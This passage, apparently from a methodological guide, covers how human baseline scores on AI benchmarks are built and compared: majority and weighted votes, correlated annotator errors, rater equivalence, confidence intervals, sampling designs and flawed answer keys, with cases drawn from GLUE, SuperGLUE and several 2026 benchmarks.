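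These figures probably make majority votes look more accurate than they would be on an ordinary benchmark. Kohli's answer key was the majority view of the same 100 annotators, so a misconception that most of them shared would have counted as the right answer. With a key from another source, that misconception would count as an error shared by most of the panel.

Shared errors also make panels look more certain than they should. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers, each with a 70% chance of being right. When the advisers were independent, at least two took each side on about 95% of questions. This fell to 82.5% with moderate correlation and 63% with stronger correlation. The individual advisers were no more accurate, and panels in which everyone was wrong became more common. High agreement among annotators therefore isn't enough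 to show that a majority-vote score reflects skill.

### Questions with more than two options

Many reasoning benchmarks offer four or more options, so the most common answer can win without a majority. This is strictly a plurality vote, though papers usually call it a majority vote.

Plurality voting can help even when people are wrong more often than right. Suppose each of five people picks the correct option 40% of the time and each of three wrong options 20%. With random tie-breaking, the vote is right about 51% of the time, because the wrong votes are split among three options. If all the wrong votes went to a single tempting option, individual accuracy would still be 40%, but the vote would be right only 31.7% of the time, as on a two-option question.

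Whether a majority vote scores higher than the individual voters on a multiple-choice test therefore depends partly on how the test's creators wrote the wrong options. The vote will score lower on a test where each question has one wrong option designed to tempt people than on a test where each has three equally implausible wrong options, even if individuals do equally well on both.

### Giving reliable annotators more weight

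A simple majority vote gives careful and careless annotators equal weight. If three annotators answer two-option questions independently, one with 90% accuracy and the other two with 70%, their majority is right 86.8% of the time, which is less often than the best annotator alone.

If we knew each person's accuracy $p$, the best weight for an independent voter on a two-option question would be $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The 90% annotator would get a weight of about 2.2 and the other two about 0.85 each, so the first would always outvote the others and the panel would score 90%.

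Researchers normally don't know these accuracies in advance. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates them without an answer key. It first treats the majority answers as provisionally correct. It then estimates how often each annotator gives each answer when a particular answer is correct, which can reveal someone who says "yes" too readily. It uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each answer to each question is correct, giving more weight to people with better records. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates barely change.

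The method handles shared misconceptions poorly because it assumes that annotators' errors are independent given the correct answer. If four people give the same wrong answer, the method treats their agreement as a sign of reliability and rates the fifth person, who answered correctly, as less reliable. It also needs a fair number of answers from each annotator, which a crowdsourced study with hundreds of workers may not have.

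Kohli tested this and other weighting methods on panels of nine language models. On one set of questions, Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% against 72.0% for a simple vote, and on another it scored 89.5% against 88.7%. Weighting the models by their measured accuracy, which requires the answer key, improved the first score by only 0.2 points. The models' errors are much more strongly correlated than people's, so weighting might help a human panel more. But if a researcher uses the benchmark's own key to set the weights, the human score will be too high unless it comes from separate questions.

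### When the "majority" is one or two people

A reported majority vote can rest on little data. *DynaPix* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether a model can predict physical events. The test-taker watches a clip from a simulated scene and picks which of four candidate frames shows what happens next. Its reported human score is the majority vote of three annotators on 59 items.

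Only 19 of those 59 items had three annotators, while 30 had two and 10 had one, for a total of 127 judgments. With one annotator, the "vote" is that person's answer. With two, they either agree or tie. If researchers break ties at random, a vote of two has the same expected accuracy as one person, because on average the tie-break replaces a wrong answer with a right one as often as it does the reverse. Voting therefore could not be expected to improve on a single opinion for 40 of the 59 items.

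| Question type | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Vote | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene just after a collision | 58.3% | 40.0% | 63.6% | 58.3% | 71.1% |
| Scene one or two seconds later | 83.3% | 100.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 27.3% |
| Scene shortly after some activity | 60.9% | 81.8% | 81.2% | 73.9% | 55.6% |

The majority vote doesn't score higher than the best annotator on any of the three types, and on the last type it scores well below two of the annotators. The annotators answered different subsets of the items, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with one another. The models' scores come from the main test set, which has a different mix of scenes.

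Nguyen and colleagues publish all these counts. They treat the individual scores as the main evidence and the vote as a summary, and say that the study does not measure the human ceiling. It was meant to show that people can answer the elapsed-time questions, on which every model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. It does that well, since even the lowest-scoring annotator got 83.3%. But someone could copy the row of human scores into another comparison and mistake it for the work of a full three-person panel.

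A reader can catch this problem if a paper reports how many people answered each question, which is a different number from how many people took part.

### What should a voted score be compared with?

The GLUE study compared the vote of five people with a single answer from each model. This comparison is sensible if the practical choice is between running a model once and paying five people, but it is a poor test of whether the model does better than one person. If five independent annotators each score 80% on two-option questions, their majority vote scores 94.2%. A model that scores 90% will then appear to be below human level, although it gives more correct answers than any of the five. Average individual accuracy is the right baseline for claims about "a person", and researchers can calculate it from the same answers.

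Researchers can also take a vote among a model's own answers, a method called self-consistency. They run the model many times on the same question, with some randomness, and take its most common answer. The gains vary greatly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that voting over 40 runs raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model from 2022, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a test of school mathematics problems. But in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), voting over 64 answers raised the average score of the small model Qwen3-8B only from 50.0 to 52.2.

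Voting can also lower a model's score. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote over three runs of Google's Gemini scored 77.4 on questions about videos, while a single run scored 78.5. The runs tended to misread a scene in the same way, so the vote kept the mistake. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that for small models, voting reduced expected accuracy on most problems in a difficult science benchmark.

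The mixed-difficulty example explains both results. As the number of runs grows, the majority vote converges on the answer the model gives most often to each question. Voting therefore removes the model's occasional mistakes on questions where that answer is right, but also removes its occasional correct answers on questions where it is wrong.

Five runs of one model are not much like five people, because the runs differ only by chance, whereas the people differ in what they know and how they think. Votes from different models may not be independent either. Kohli's nine models came from seven families but were worth only about 2.2 independent votes on the main set of questions. Their vote scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from nine independent voters with the same error rates. No arrangement of models quite reproduces a human panel, so it is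 best to report the model's single-answer and voted scores side by side, with the number of runs.

### How many people is a model worth?

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, define a model's rater equivalence as the smallest number of people whose combined judgment matches the model's performance, so evaluators don't have to choose one panel size in advance. They designed the measure mainly for tasks with no objectively correct answer, such as deciding whether a comment is offensive.

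The procedure starts with a dataset in which several people have labelled every item. Researchers set aside one person's labels and measure how well the model predicts them. They form panels of one, two, three or more from the remaining people, combine each panel's labels, and measure how well the panels predict the same person. They repeat this with different people set aside and average the results. Resnick and colleagues call the plot of average score against panel size a power curve. The model's rater equivalence is the panel size at which the curve reaches the model's score. A rater equivalence of 1.96 means that the model scores as well as a process that asks two people about 96% of the items and one person about the rest.

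A majority vote exaggerates how much people agree, which is a reason to predict one person's labels instead. If 60% of people would call each comment offensive, a model that always answers "offensive" agrees with a random person 60% of the time, but it agrees with the majority of a very large panel almost 100% of the time.

One of their cases is a classifier that Jigsaw, a Google unit, developed to detect personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. Between 10 and 20 people had labelled each comment. On a random sample of 2,000 comments, the classifier was equivalent to 7.63 people after its probabilities were adjusted to match real frequencies, and to 4.24 people without that adjustment. Its developers had estimated that it was equivalent to between three and five people, but they used a different sample and treated a ten-person majority as the truth.

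The figure of 7.63 is less precise than it looks. The power curve is almost flat at that point, because an eighth person adds very little to seven, so a tiny change in the classifier's score changes the rater equivalence by several people. The result also depends on how the panel's labels are combined, since a poor method lowers the panel's score and makes the model look equivalent to more people. Resnick and colleagues use a method that learns from the rest of the data how often a given pattern of labels is followed by another "yes". When they measured how well Reddit votes predict which of two images people prefer, this method gave a rater equivalence of 2.39, while using the share of labels on each side gave 11.41.

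Most reasoning benchmarks have objective answers, and Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring directly against such answers when they exist. Researchers can still build the curve by scoring panels of different sizes against the answer key. If annotators are independent and each is right 80% of the time on two-option questions, panels of three and four both score 89.6%, with ties broken at random, and a panel of five scores 94.2%. A model that scores 92% would be equivalent to a panel of about four and a half people.

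On the test with half easy and half hard questions, however, the vote never scores above 66.2%, however large the panel. A model that scored 70% would have an infinite rater equivalence, even though it got three questions in ten wrong, because the majority keeps outvoting the members who know the answers to the hard questions. Resnick and colleagues consider only panels whose members judge separately. The same people might do much better if the members who know the answers could explain their reasoning to the others.

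## How many questions and how many people are enough?

A human score depends on which questions the researchers drew from the benchmark and which people they hired. Adding questions reduces the error from the choice of questions but not the error from the choice of people, so a study with thousands of answers can still be imprecise if they all came from three annotators.

### Error from the choice of questions

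Suppose researchers draw $n$ questions at random and get one right-or-wrong result for each, from one person or from a panel's vote. If the share correct is $p$, its standard error, the typical distance between the score on such a sample and the score on all questions of that kind, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The range within 1.96 standard errors of a measured score is called a 95% confidence interval because about 95% of samples give a range that contains the true score. For a score of 90% on 100 questions, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 84% to 96%.

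| Questions | Score of 50% | Score of 80% | Score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±15.5 | ±12.4 | ±9.3 |
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±7.8 | ±5.9 |
| 300 | ±5.7 | ±4.5 | ±3.4 |
| 500 | ±4.4 | ±3.5 | ±2.6 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±2.5 | ±1.9 |

Halving the error takes four times as many questions. Tedeschi and colleagues found that most human scores on SuperGLUE came from small subsets of the questions. Subsets of that size can show a 20-point gap but not a 3-point one. Even the 500 questions per task in the GLUE study were too few to settle some comparisons. On QNLI, BERT scored 1.5 points higher than people, but the human score of 91.2% was uncertain by about 2.5 points.

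The error is smaller if the subset is a large part of the benchmark and we only want to know how people would score on that benchmark. We then multiply the standard error by $\sqrt{(N-n)/(N-1)}$, where $N$ is the number of questions in the benchmark and $n$ is the number in the subset. For 300 questions out of 1,000, this reduces the error by about 16%. The correction doesn't apply to a claim about an ability, such as reading comprehension, because the benchmark is then only a sample of the questions someone could have written.

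### The Wilson interval

The simple formula works badly for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%. On COPA, a SuperGLUE task, the human panel got all 100 sampled questions right, so the formula gives a standard error of zero. This wrongly implies that the panel would never miss a COPA question.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising, and its limits are

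$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For the perfect COPA score, the interval runs from 96.3% to 100%. It never extends past 100%, and for high scores it extends further below the observed score than above it. With several hundred questions and a score that isn't close to 0% or 100%, the two methods give nearly the same interval.

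### Five people, 300 questions and 1,500 answers

For the human baseline of *PsycheMME*, the benchmark about social understanding in videos, five annotators each answered the same 300 questions. They got 1,279 of the 1,500 answers right, or 85.27%. If we put 1,500 into the formula, the interval is plus or minus 1.8 points.

That calculation assumes the 1,500 answers are independent, but several of the five annotators are likely to get the same obscure video wrong. In the extreme case, where all five always succeed or fail together, four of them add no information, which leaves only 300 separate results and an interval of plus or minus 4.0.

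The true standard error lies between these two, depending on the correlation $\rho$ between two people's results on the same question. When $k$ people answer each question, the variance (the square of the standard error) is $1 + (k-1)\rho$ times what it would be if all the answers were independent. This factor is the denominator of Kohli's formula for counting effective votes.

| Correlation between two people's results | Equivalent number of independent answers | 95% interval |
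|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | ±1.8 |
| 0.2 | 833 | ±2.4 |
| 0.5 | 500 | ±3.1 |
| 1 | 300 | ±4.0 |

The five annotators probably missed many of the same questions. Their scores range from 84.33% to 86.67%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If they were equally able and their results were unrelated, the standard deviation would typically be about 2 points. But five scores are weak evidence, and unrelated results would be this close by chance about one time in eight.

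Anyone with the individual answers can calculate the right error without estimating a correlation. First work out the share of people who got each question right, then treat those shares as the data and divide their standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$. In the ten-question example with annotators A, B and C, the shares are 100% for three questions, 67% for five, 33% for one and 0% for one. The average individual accuracy of 66.7% then has an interval of about plus or minus 19 points. Treating the 30 answers as independent gives plus or minus 17. (Ten questions are really too few for either figure to be reliable.)

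Statisticians call this a clustered standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a statistical guide to testing language models, gives the formulas for model scores, which have the same problem when a model answers each question several times. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, the clustered error can be more than three times the naive one. But with five answers per question, the ratio can't exceed $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2.

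Questions can also be related to one another. PsycheMME's 1,000 questions come from 630 video episodes, and someone who misreads a scene may miss every question about it. Its intervals for model scores allow for this by keeping questions from the same episode together, but it gives no interval for the human score. With the eight question types weighted equally, the best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 85.68% on the full benchmark, and people scored 84.82% on their sample. That 0.86-point gap is well within the uncertainty, even if the questions are treated as independent.

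McCaslin and colleagues ask that any report of a human baseline include the number of participants and a measure of statistical uncertainty. They want the uncertainty given as numbers, because readers can't recover exact values from unlabelled error bars.

### Error from the choice of people

All of these intervals treat the annotators as fixed, so they describe only how the same five people might have scored on other questions, not how people in general would score.

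Suppose individual accuracy in a population has a standard deviation of 5 points, and researchers test a random group on so many questions that they learn each person's accuracy exactly, so adding questions wouldn't make the results more precise. With 30 people, the confidence interval for the population average is plus or minus 1.9 points. With five people it is plus or minus 6.2, and with three it is 12.4. The interval widens so quickly because the researchers must also estimate how much people differ, which they can't do precisely from three scores.

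A simpler calculation needs no assumption about how widely scores are spread. A randomly chosen person is equally likely to score above or below the population median, so three people have a 25% chance of all scoring on the same side of it. When that happens, the full range of their scores excludes the median. With five people, the chance falls to about 6%.

Annotators are rarely a random sample. Researchers recruit colleagues, students or whoever accepts the job on a crowdwork platform, and no formula corrects for that. PsycheMME's five annotators performed alike, but that doesn't establish that five people with a different education or from a different country would score about 85%.

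### Resampling questions and people together

The bootstrap is a way of estimating error by drawing new samples from the data already collected. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, describe a version that covers both sources of error. For a study in which everyone answered every question, it works as follows:

1. Draw as many questions as the study had, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
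2. Draw as many people as the study had, in the same way.
3. Build a new table from the answers those people gave to those questions, and calculate the score.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more. The range that holds the middle 95% of the scores is the confidence interval.

An annotator who is careless on one question is likely to be careless on the next. A shortcut that draws people separately for each question, as if each had gone to different people, loses that pattern. Pandita and colleagues measured the effect using 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety. They simulated two models, one that matched the raters and one with 30% of its responses randomly altered, and tested whether the ratings could tell them apart. The shortcut made the evidence for a difference look stronger than it was. With 5,000 ratings, 40 per conversation, it gave a p-value of 0.019,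 compared with 0.045 when the same people carried over between conversations. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.)

Many crowdsourced studies give each batch of questions to a different group, so the resampling has to keep the batches together. In a set of online comments rated for toxicity in batches of 20, keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed to find a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. Researchers can do this only if they record which person gave which answer, and public datasets often leave that out.

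Resampling people doesn't work well with few annotators. Three people can form only ten different groups of three when repeats are allowed. On average, the method also understates the variance due to people by a third with three annotators and by a fifth with five. It also tends to lower the solved-by-anyone rate, because a group with repeated members can never solve more questions than the original group and usually solves fewer. For that score, it is safer to resample the questions and keep the panel fixed, as long as the paper says the interval applies to that panel.

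### Choosing which questions people answer

A simple random sample gives every question the same chance of selection. It is easy to describe and fair on average, but a small one can contain too many hard questions by chance.

Stratified sampling prevents this by fixing how many questions come from each group. On the test where people get 90% of the easy half right and 40% of the hard half, a simple random sample of 100 questions gives an interval of plus or minus 9.3 points. Sampling exactly 50 questions from each half narrows it to plus or minus 8.0, which would otherwise take a simple random sample of 138. Stratifying also ensures that each half has enough questions to report accuracy by difficulty, though those separate scores are less precise, at plus or minus 8 points for the easy half and 14 for the hard half.

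Researchers have to sort the questions by type or difficulty before people answer them. Benchmarks usually label question types, but difficulty is harder to know in advance. Researchers can estimate it from the creators' ratings or a small pilot. If they sample equal numbers of questions from groups of unequal size, they have to weight each group's score by its share of the benchmark to estimate the overall score.

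Questions described as "randomly sampled" may still have been deliberately spread across question types. At least 258 of PsycheMME's 1,000 questions are about inferring psychological states, so a simple random draw of 300 should contain about 77 or more, but the human sample contains 36. The sample must have been spread more evenly over the eight types, so a plain average over its answers gives the smaller types too much weight. This hardly matters here because humans score between 79% and 92% on all eight types.

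### AGORA's matched subset

Researchers can also choose questions on which models score about the same as they do on the full benchmark. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGORA*, did this for a test of 362 questions, each of which requires finding evidence across several workplace documents and calculating a single number. For the human test, they drew 40 questions at random, five from each of eight professional domains, and required that every model's accuracy stay close to its full score and that the models keep the same ranking.

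The annotators were graduate researchers with the same documents and text-search tool as the models. They worked without seeing the answers, which they checked and confirmed afterwards, and nobody answered a question they had helped to write. They got 33 of the 40 questions right (82.5%), compared with 60.0% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The Wilson interval for the human score runs from about 68% to 91%, which is consistent with people missing anywhere from one question in ten to nearly one in three. The lower end is above the model's score, so the human lead is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of questions. The interval is approximate because the questions were not a simple random sample, and a test that paired the human and model results question by question would be more informative.

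| Model | All 362 questions | Subset of 40 | All 50 business questions | Business questions in the subset (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% | 60.0% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.7% | 55.0% | 38% | 20% |
| GLM-5.1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 38% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.9% | 45.0% | 42% | 0% |

The overall scores match closely because Guo and colleagues chose the subset to make them match. The subset's business questions are much harder for these models than business questions in general, but easier questions from other domains offset this. The subset is therefore not a reliable guide to performance in a single domain. The human scores by domain are also unreliable, because a score of 60% means three right out of five, with a Wilson interval from 23% to 88%.

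Matching protects against a subset that is unusually hard or easy for models. It also prevents researchers from picking questions that suit people, because the matching conditions used only existing model results. But it can't guarantee that the 40 questions are typical for people, who may struggle with different questions than models do. There is no way to check this, because nobody answered the other 322 questions. How much matching reduces the standard error of the human score depends on the correlation between people's and models' results across questions. If the correlation is 0.7, the reduction can be up to about 29%. At 0.3, it is less than 5%.

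Guo and colleagues built the full benchmark by removing every question that three models, including GPT-5.5, all answered correctly. When they gave 102 of the discarded questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no part in the filtering, it got 92.2% right, so people could have led by at most 7.8 points on those. The 22.5-point lead was therefore measured on questions chosen partly because models fail them, and matching the subset to the full benchmark preserves that bias.

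### More questions or more answers per question?

With a fixed budget, collecting more answers per question means asking fewer questions. Most research on this trade-off is about labelling data, where people's answers become the key used to score models.

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that, with a fixed and large enough budget of human labels, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of picking the more accurate of two models. This goes against the common practice of collecting several labels, such as three or five, for each of fewer items and using the majority. The proof assumes that the models classify items into two categories and that each label is more likely to be right than wrong. Dorner and Hardt also checked almost five billion combinations of smaller numbers by computer and found no real exception.

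Wrong labels shrink the better model's lead without reversing it. If labels are right 80% of the time, a true lead of 10 points looks like 6 points on average. Taking the majority of three labels raises accuracy to 89.6%, which increases the apparent lead by 32%, to 7.9 points. Spending the same money on three times as many items reduces the random error by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, which improves the ratio of lead to error by 73%. A majority of three can improve the apparent lead by at most 50%, however accurate the labels are.

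Dorner and Hardt note that the result can fail when new items are expensive or when labelling errors favour the worse model. They add that it doesn't apply when we want a model's exact accuracy instead of a ranking. For example, if labels are right 80% of the time, a perfect model would score only 80%.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated the same trade-off. They fitted a simulator to real ratings of toxic comments, unsafe chatbot replies, offensive text and job-related tweets. They then varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000, and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, to see which designs could distinguish a good model from a slightly worse one.

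The best design depended on the measure. When the models had to match the most common human answer, one or two raters per item were best on four of the five sets of ratings. On the fifth, which had twelve answer options, 100 raters per item were best. When the models had to match the whole spread of answers, such as a 70–30 split, the best designs used between 40 and 240 raters per item. Google Research advises using more items to measure accuracy and often more than ten raters per item to capture the range of opinion. It says about 1,000 ratings in total are enough if researchers balance items and raters well. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) likewise found that the best use of a fixed budget was sometimes as many as 100 responses per item.

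### What carries over to measuring people

In a human baseline, the answer key already exists and people take the test. More questions are still better than more people per question for measuring average individual accuracy, but for a simpler reason than the one in Dorner and Hardt's proof. For a fixed total number of answers, the variance is proportional to $1 + (k-1)\rho$, where $k$ is the number of people answering each question and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results on the same question. The variance is therefore smallest with one person per question, unless people's results are uncorrelated, in which case the number per question makes no difference.

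The theorem itself doesn't apply to human baselines. Labelling uses a majority vote to correct errors in the answer key, but in a human baseline the vote is a different quantity from an individual's score, so measuring how a panel of five performs requires five answers per question. The proof also assumes that each label is more likely right than wrong, which is often untrue of people's answers to hard reasoning questions.

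The finding about the spread of opinion broadly applies to reasoning benchmarks too. Each question needs answers from several people to show whether a missed question is hard for everyone or only for the person who missed it, and to measure the solved-by-anyone rate. But the figures of ten raters and 1,000 ratings come from subjective judgments, such as ratings of offensiveness, and there's no reason to expect the same numbers for mathematics problems.

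The 2025 simulations also treated every rating as if it came from a different person. Pandita and colleagues' 2026 study of the chatbot conversations tracked which person gave each rating. Its most efficient design for accuracy used 40 raters per conversation, whereas the earlier simulation favoured one. The two studies simulated the worse model differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, collecting one answer per question is good advice only if the answers come from many people.

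### How to spend 600 answers

Suppose researchers can collect 600 answers. They could ask 600 questions with one person answering each, 200 questions with three people answering each, or 120 questions with five people answering each. To compare these designs, assume that people average 80% accuracy, that their accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that two people's results on the same question have a correlation of 0.3.

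| | 600 × 1 | 200 × 3 | 120 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual accuracy, a new person for every answer | ±3.2 | ±4.0 | ±4.7 |
| Average individual accuracy, the same one, three or five people throughout | ±10.3 | ±6.9 | ±6.4 |
| Majority-vote accuracy, if it is 85% | Can't estimate | ±4.9, for panels of three | ±6.4, for panels of five |
| Solved-by-anyone rate | Can't estimate | For groups of three | For groups of up to five |
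| How often people miss the same questions | Can't estimate | Roughly | Better for each question, but on fewer questions |

The designs rank in opposite orders in the first two rows. With a new person for every answer, 600 questions give the most precise average. If one person answers all 600, the average measures that person very well but is a poor estimate of how anyone else would do. The intervals in the second row are also too narrow in practice, because they are calculated as if the researchers already knew how much people differ.

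Hiring 600 people to give one answer each is rarely practical, but it isn't necessary. Thirty people who each answer 20 different questions would give an interval of plus or minus 3.6 points, almost as narrow as the narrowest in the table.

The votes in the third row come from particular panels. With five answers per question, researchers can also calculate how panels of three would have done, by averaging over the ten ways of choosing three people from five. They can't calculate how panels of five would have done from only three answers per question. The design with 120 questions and five answers to each is therefore the most informative for studying how panels improve with size, even though 120 questions are few.

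Researchers who want to measure both average accuracy and agreement can split the budget. For example, they could put 400 questions to one person each and another 40 to five people each. The voted score on the 40 questions would have an interval of about 11 points either side, so it would give only a rough idea of how much voting helps. But those questions would show whether people tend to miss the same ones, and the other 400 would keep the average reasonably precise.

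## What if the answer key is wrong or disputed?

Accuracy measures agreement with the answer key, so a correct answer is marked wrong wherever the key is mistaken. If 6% of the key is wrong, someone who answers every question correctly scores 94%. A model can score higher only by reproducing some of the key's errors. A model that scores 100% has answered 94% of the questions correctly, but its score is six points higher than that of a person who made no mistakes.

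A model can reproduce errors in the answer key by luck, or because it shares a misconception with the key's writers. It may also have learned the writers' habits from labelled examples, or its training data may have included the key. Human annotators can also reproduce errors by luck or through a shared misconception, but they have rarely seen thousands of labelled examples.

On questions with two options, the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a share $e$ of the key is wrong, at random, and a test-taker is truly right on a share $a$ of the questions. The measured score is

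$$s = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

The first term covers right answers that match a correct key, and the second covers wrong answers that match a wrong key. Key errors lower the test-taker's score by $e(2a-1)$, so the most accurate test-takers lose the most. If 6% of the key is wrong, a person who is right 80% of the time loses 3.6 points. A majority vote of five such people, if they err independently, is right 94.2% of the time and loses 5.3 points. Adding annotators can't fix the key, because a more accurate panel disagrees with its wrong answers more often.

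### Why an answer may not match the key

Some keys are plainly wrong. Tedeschi and colleagues found a SuperGLUE question that asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The key's answer is "yes", although the accompanying passage calls shower gel a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. On another task, the key accepts "mass of the object" as a factor in how things move but rejects "the object's mass", so nobody who answers consistently can get both right.

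When the key isn't plainly wrong, a person's answer may differ from it for three common reasons. The person may have made a real mistake, the question may have more than one defensible answer, or the labellers may have followed a convention that nobody told the person about. Only a real mistake is evidence about the person's ability.

In one ambiguous SuperGLUE question, the task is to decide whether "Women are poorly represented in parliament" follows from a sentence about most Pacific countries. The answer key gives "yes", but a reader who takes the quoted statement to be about parliaments everywhere could reasonably disagree. Technical questions can be ambiguous too. In CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, one problem was to find the energy of a magnetic system, but it didn't include which of two conventions defined the interaction between particles. The choice of convention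 changes the energy by a factor of four.

Quora's question pairs are an example of labels that depend on an unstated convention. In the sample that Nangia and Bowman printed, the key marks "How do you prepare for a job interview?" and "How do I prepare for my first job interview?" as the same question. It marks a question about which European countries offer Indians mostly free university education as different from one about which countries offer Indian students free education. In both pairs, one question is roughly a narrower version of the other, so either label is defensible. People who had seen 20 examples had little chance of working out how the labellers decided such cases, and BERT, trained on 364,000 examples, scored higher than they did.

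The score alone doesn't show which of these causes is responsible. Tedeschi and colleagues recommend asking annotators to explain their answers, partly because the explanations help identify ambiguous questions. Someone who explains that a first job interview calls for different preparation has understood both questions, even if the answer is marked wrong.

### The questions on which all five GLUE workers agreed

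Nangia and Bowman looked for the effect of unclear labels by rescoring only the questions on which all five workers agreed. They reasoned that workers might disagree either because the instructions didn't cover a case or because the question was hard. BERT had learned the labelling rules from large training sets, so its score should rise only because hard questions had been removed.

| Task | People, all sampled questions | BERT, full test set | People's lead | People, unanimous questions | BERT, unanimous questions | People's lead |
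|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE overall | 87.1 | 80.5 | 6.6 | 93.7 | 83.5 | 10.2 |
| QQP (Quora pairs) | 80.4 | 89.3 | −8.9 | 89.4 | 92.5 | −3.1 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 80.8 | 85.4 | −4.6 | 90.2 | 88.9 | 1.3 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 91.2 | 92.7 | −1.5 | 95.1 | 93.6 | 1.5 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 66.4 | 60.5 | 5.9 | 83.6 | 69.2 | 14.4 |
| WNLI (pronouns) | 95.9 | 65.1 | 30.8 | 97.5 | 59.3 | 38.2 |

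People gained 6.6 points and BERT gained 3.0, so the human lead grew by 3.6 points according to the paper's table of scores, though its text gives 3.1. BERT had led on three tasks but now led only on the Quora pairs, and by much less than before. Nangia and Bowman take the large human gains on Quora and MRPC as support for their view that imprecise guidelines had lowered people's scores.

That is probably part of the explanation, but those two tasks contribute only a little over a third of the 3.6 points. CoLA and WNLI contribute about half. On WNLI, people gained only 1.6 points. Most of the change came from a fall in BERT's score, which unclear instructions to people can't explain.

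Choosing questions by how people answered them raises the human score even if the answer key is perfect and the instructions are clear. Suppose five people each have an 80% chance of being right on any two-option question, independently of one another. Their majority vote is right on 94.2% of all questions, but on 99.9% of those where all five agree, because they rarely all make the same mistake. A model whose errors are unrelated to theirs would score the same on both sets, so keeping only the unanimous questions would raise the human score by nearly six points relative to the model's.

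The better evidence about Quora is that BERT's score fell below people's when Nangia and Bowman retrained it on only 1,000 examples. However, BERT may also have learned the task itself from a larger training set.

Keeping only the questions on which everyone agrees also removes hard ones. In the earlier test, people are right 90% of the time on the easy half and 40% on the hard half. With two options per question, all five people agree on 59% of the easy questions but only 9% of the hard ones, so hard questions fall from half of the test to 13% of what remains. On about 88% of the hard questions that remain, all five people chose the wrong answer.

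Questions that all annotators answered the same way are useful for investigating whether labels are clear, but they can't replace the full sample in a human baseline because selecting questions by agreement makes the test easier.

### When annotators' votes set the key

In some benchmarks, annotators vote to decide the answer key. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 3,595 worked solutions to problems in science and logic. The test-taker has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there isn't one.

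Three annotators marked each solution. If they disagreed, they saw one another's answers and reasons, and could change their own answer or argue against the others. After a second round, the researchers put an answer in the key if at least two annotators agreed on it, and dropped the solution if all three still differed. They also dropped solutions with a wrong final answer that the annotators had marked as error-free. In total they discarded about 15% of the solutions.

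This is a sensible way to produce a key, since discussion can expose a careless mistake that a plain vote would keep. But using the same answers as a human baseline would be circular, because the annotators' majority matches the key on every question by construction. At least two of the three annotators matched the key on every surviving question, so their average individual accuracy could not fall below two-thirds. All three agreed on 76.4% of the questions and two of three on the rest, so the average would be about 92%. (The agreement rates for the nine subject areas average 81%, which would make it about 94%.)

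Discarding questions would raise that score further, because the discarded ones include those that people found hardest to settle and solutions with wrong final answers, where the annotators had demonstrably missed an error. Removing them improves the key but also removes evidence of human mistakes. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem because they report no human score. Such a score is better measured by giving the finished test to new people, though that test no longer contains the questions on which the first group failed to agree.

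If new annotators aren't available, researchers can score each person against the others, so that no one's own vote helps set the key used to score them. With annotators A, B and C, they would compare A's answers with those of B and C, then do the same for B and for C.

Suppose three people answer two-option questions independently, and each is right 80% of the time. If each person is scored against the majority answer of all three, the average score is 84%, which is too high. If each is scored against the other two, with ties broken at random, the average is 68%, which is too low because the other two also make mistakes. SQuAD's first version also scored people against other people's answers, so its human score was probably too low.

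The low score matters less if the model is scored under the same conditions. A model that is also right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the annotators' errors, would score 68% against the same pairs, so the comparison correctly shows a tie. This method can't detect a misconception that A, B and C all share, and it doesn't undo the filtering if their votes have already decided which questions to keep.

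### Does agreement between annotators cap a machine's score?

Researchers sometimes treat agreement between people as an upper limit for machines. They reason that if two experts agree on only 68% of questions, a machine can't be expected to agree with either of them more often.

A machine can agree with human annotators more often than they agree with each other. If two annotators are each right on 80% of two-option questions and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the questions, with both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. A machine that is always right agrees with each of them 80% of the time. Any machine whose errors are unrelated to theirs will agree with each of them more than 68% of the time if it is right more than 80% of the time.

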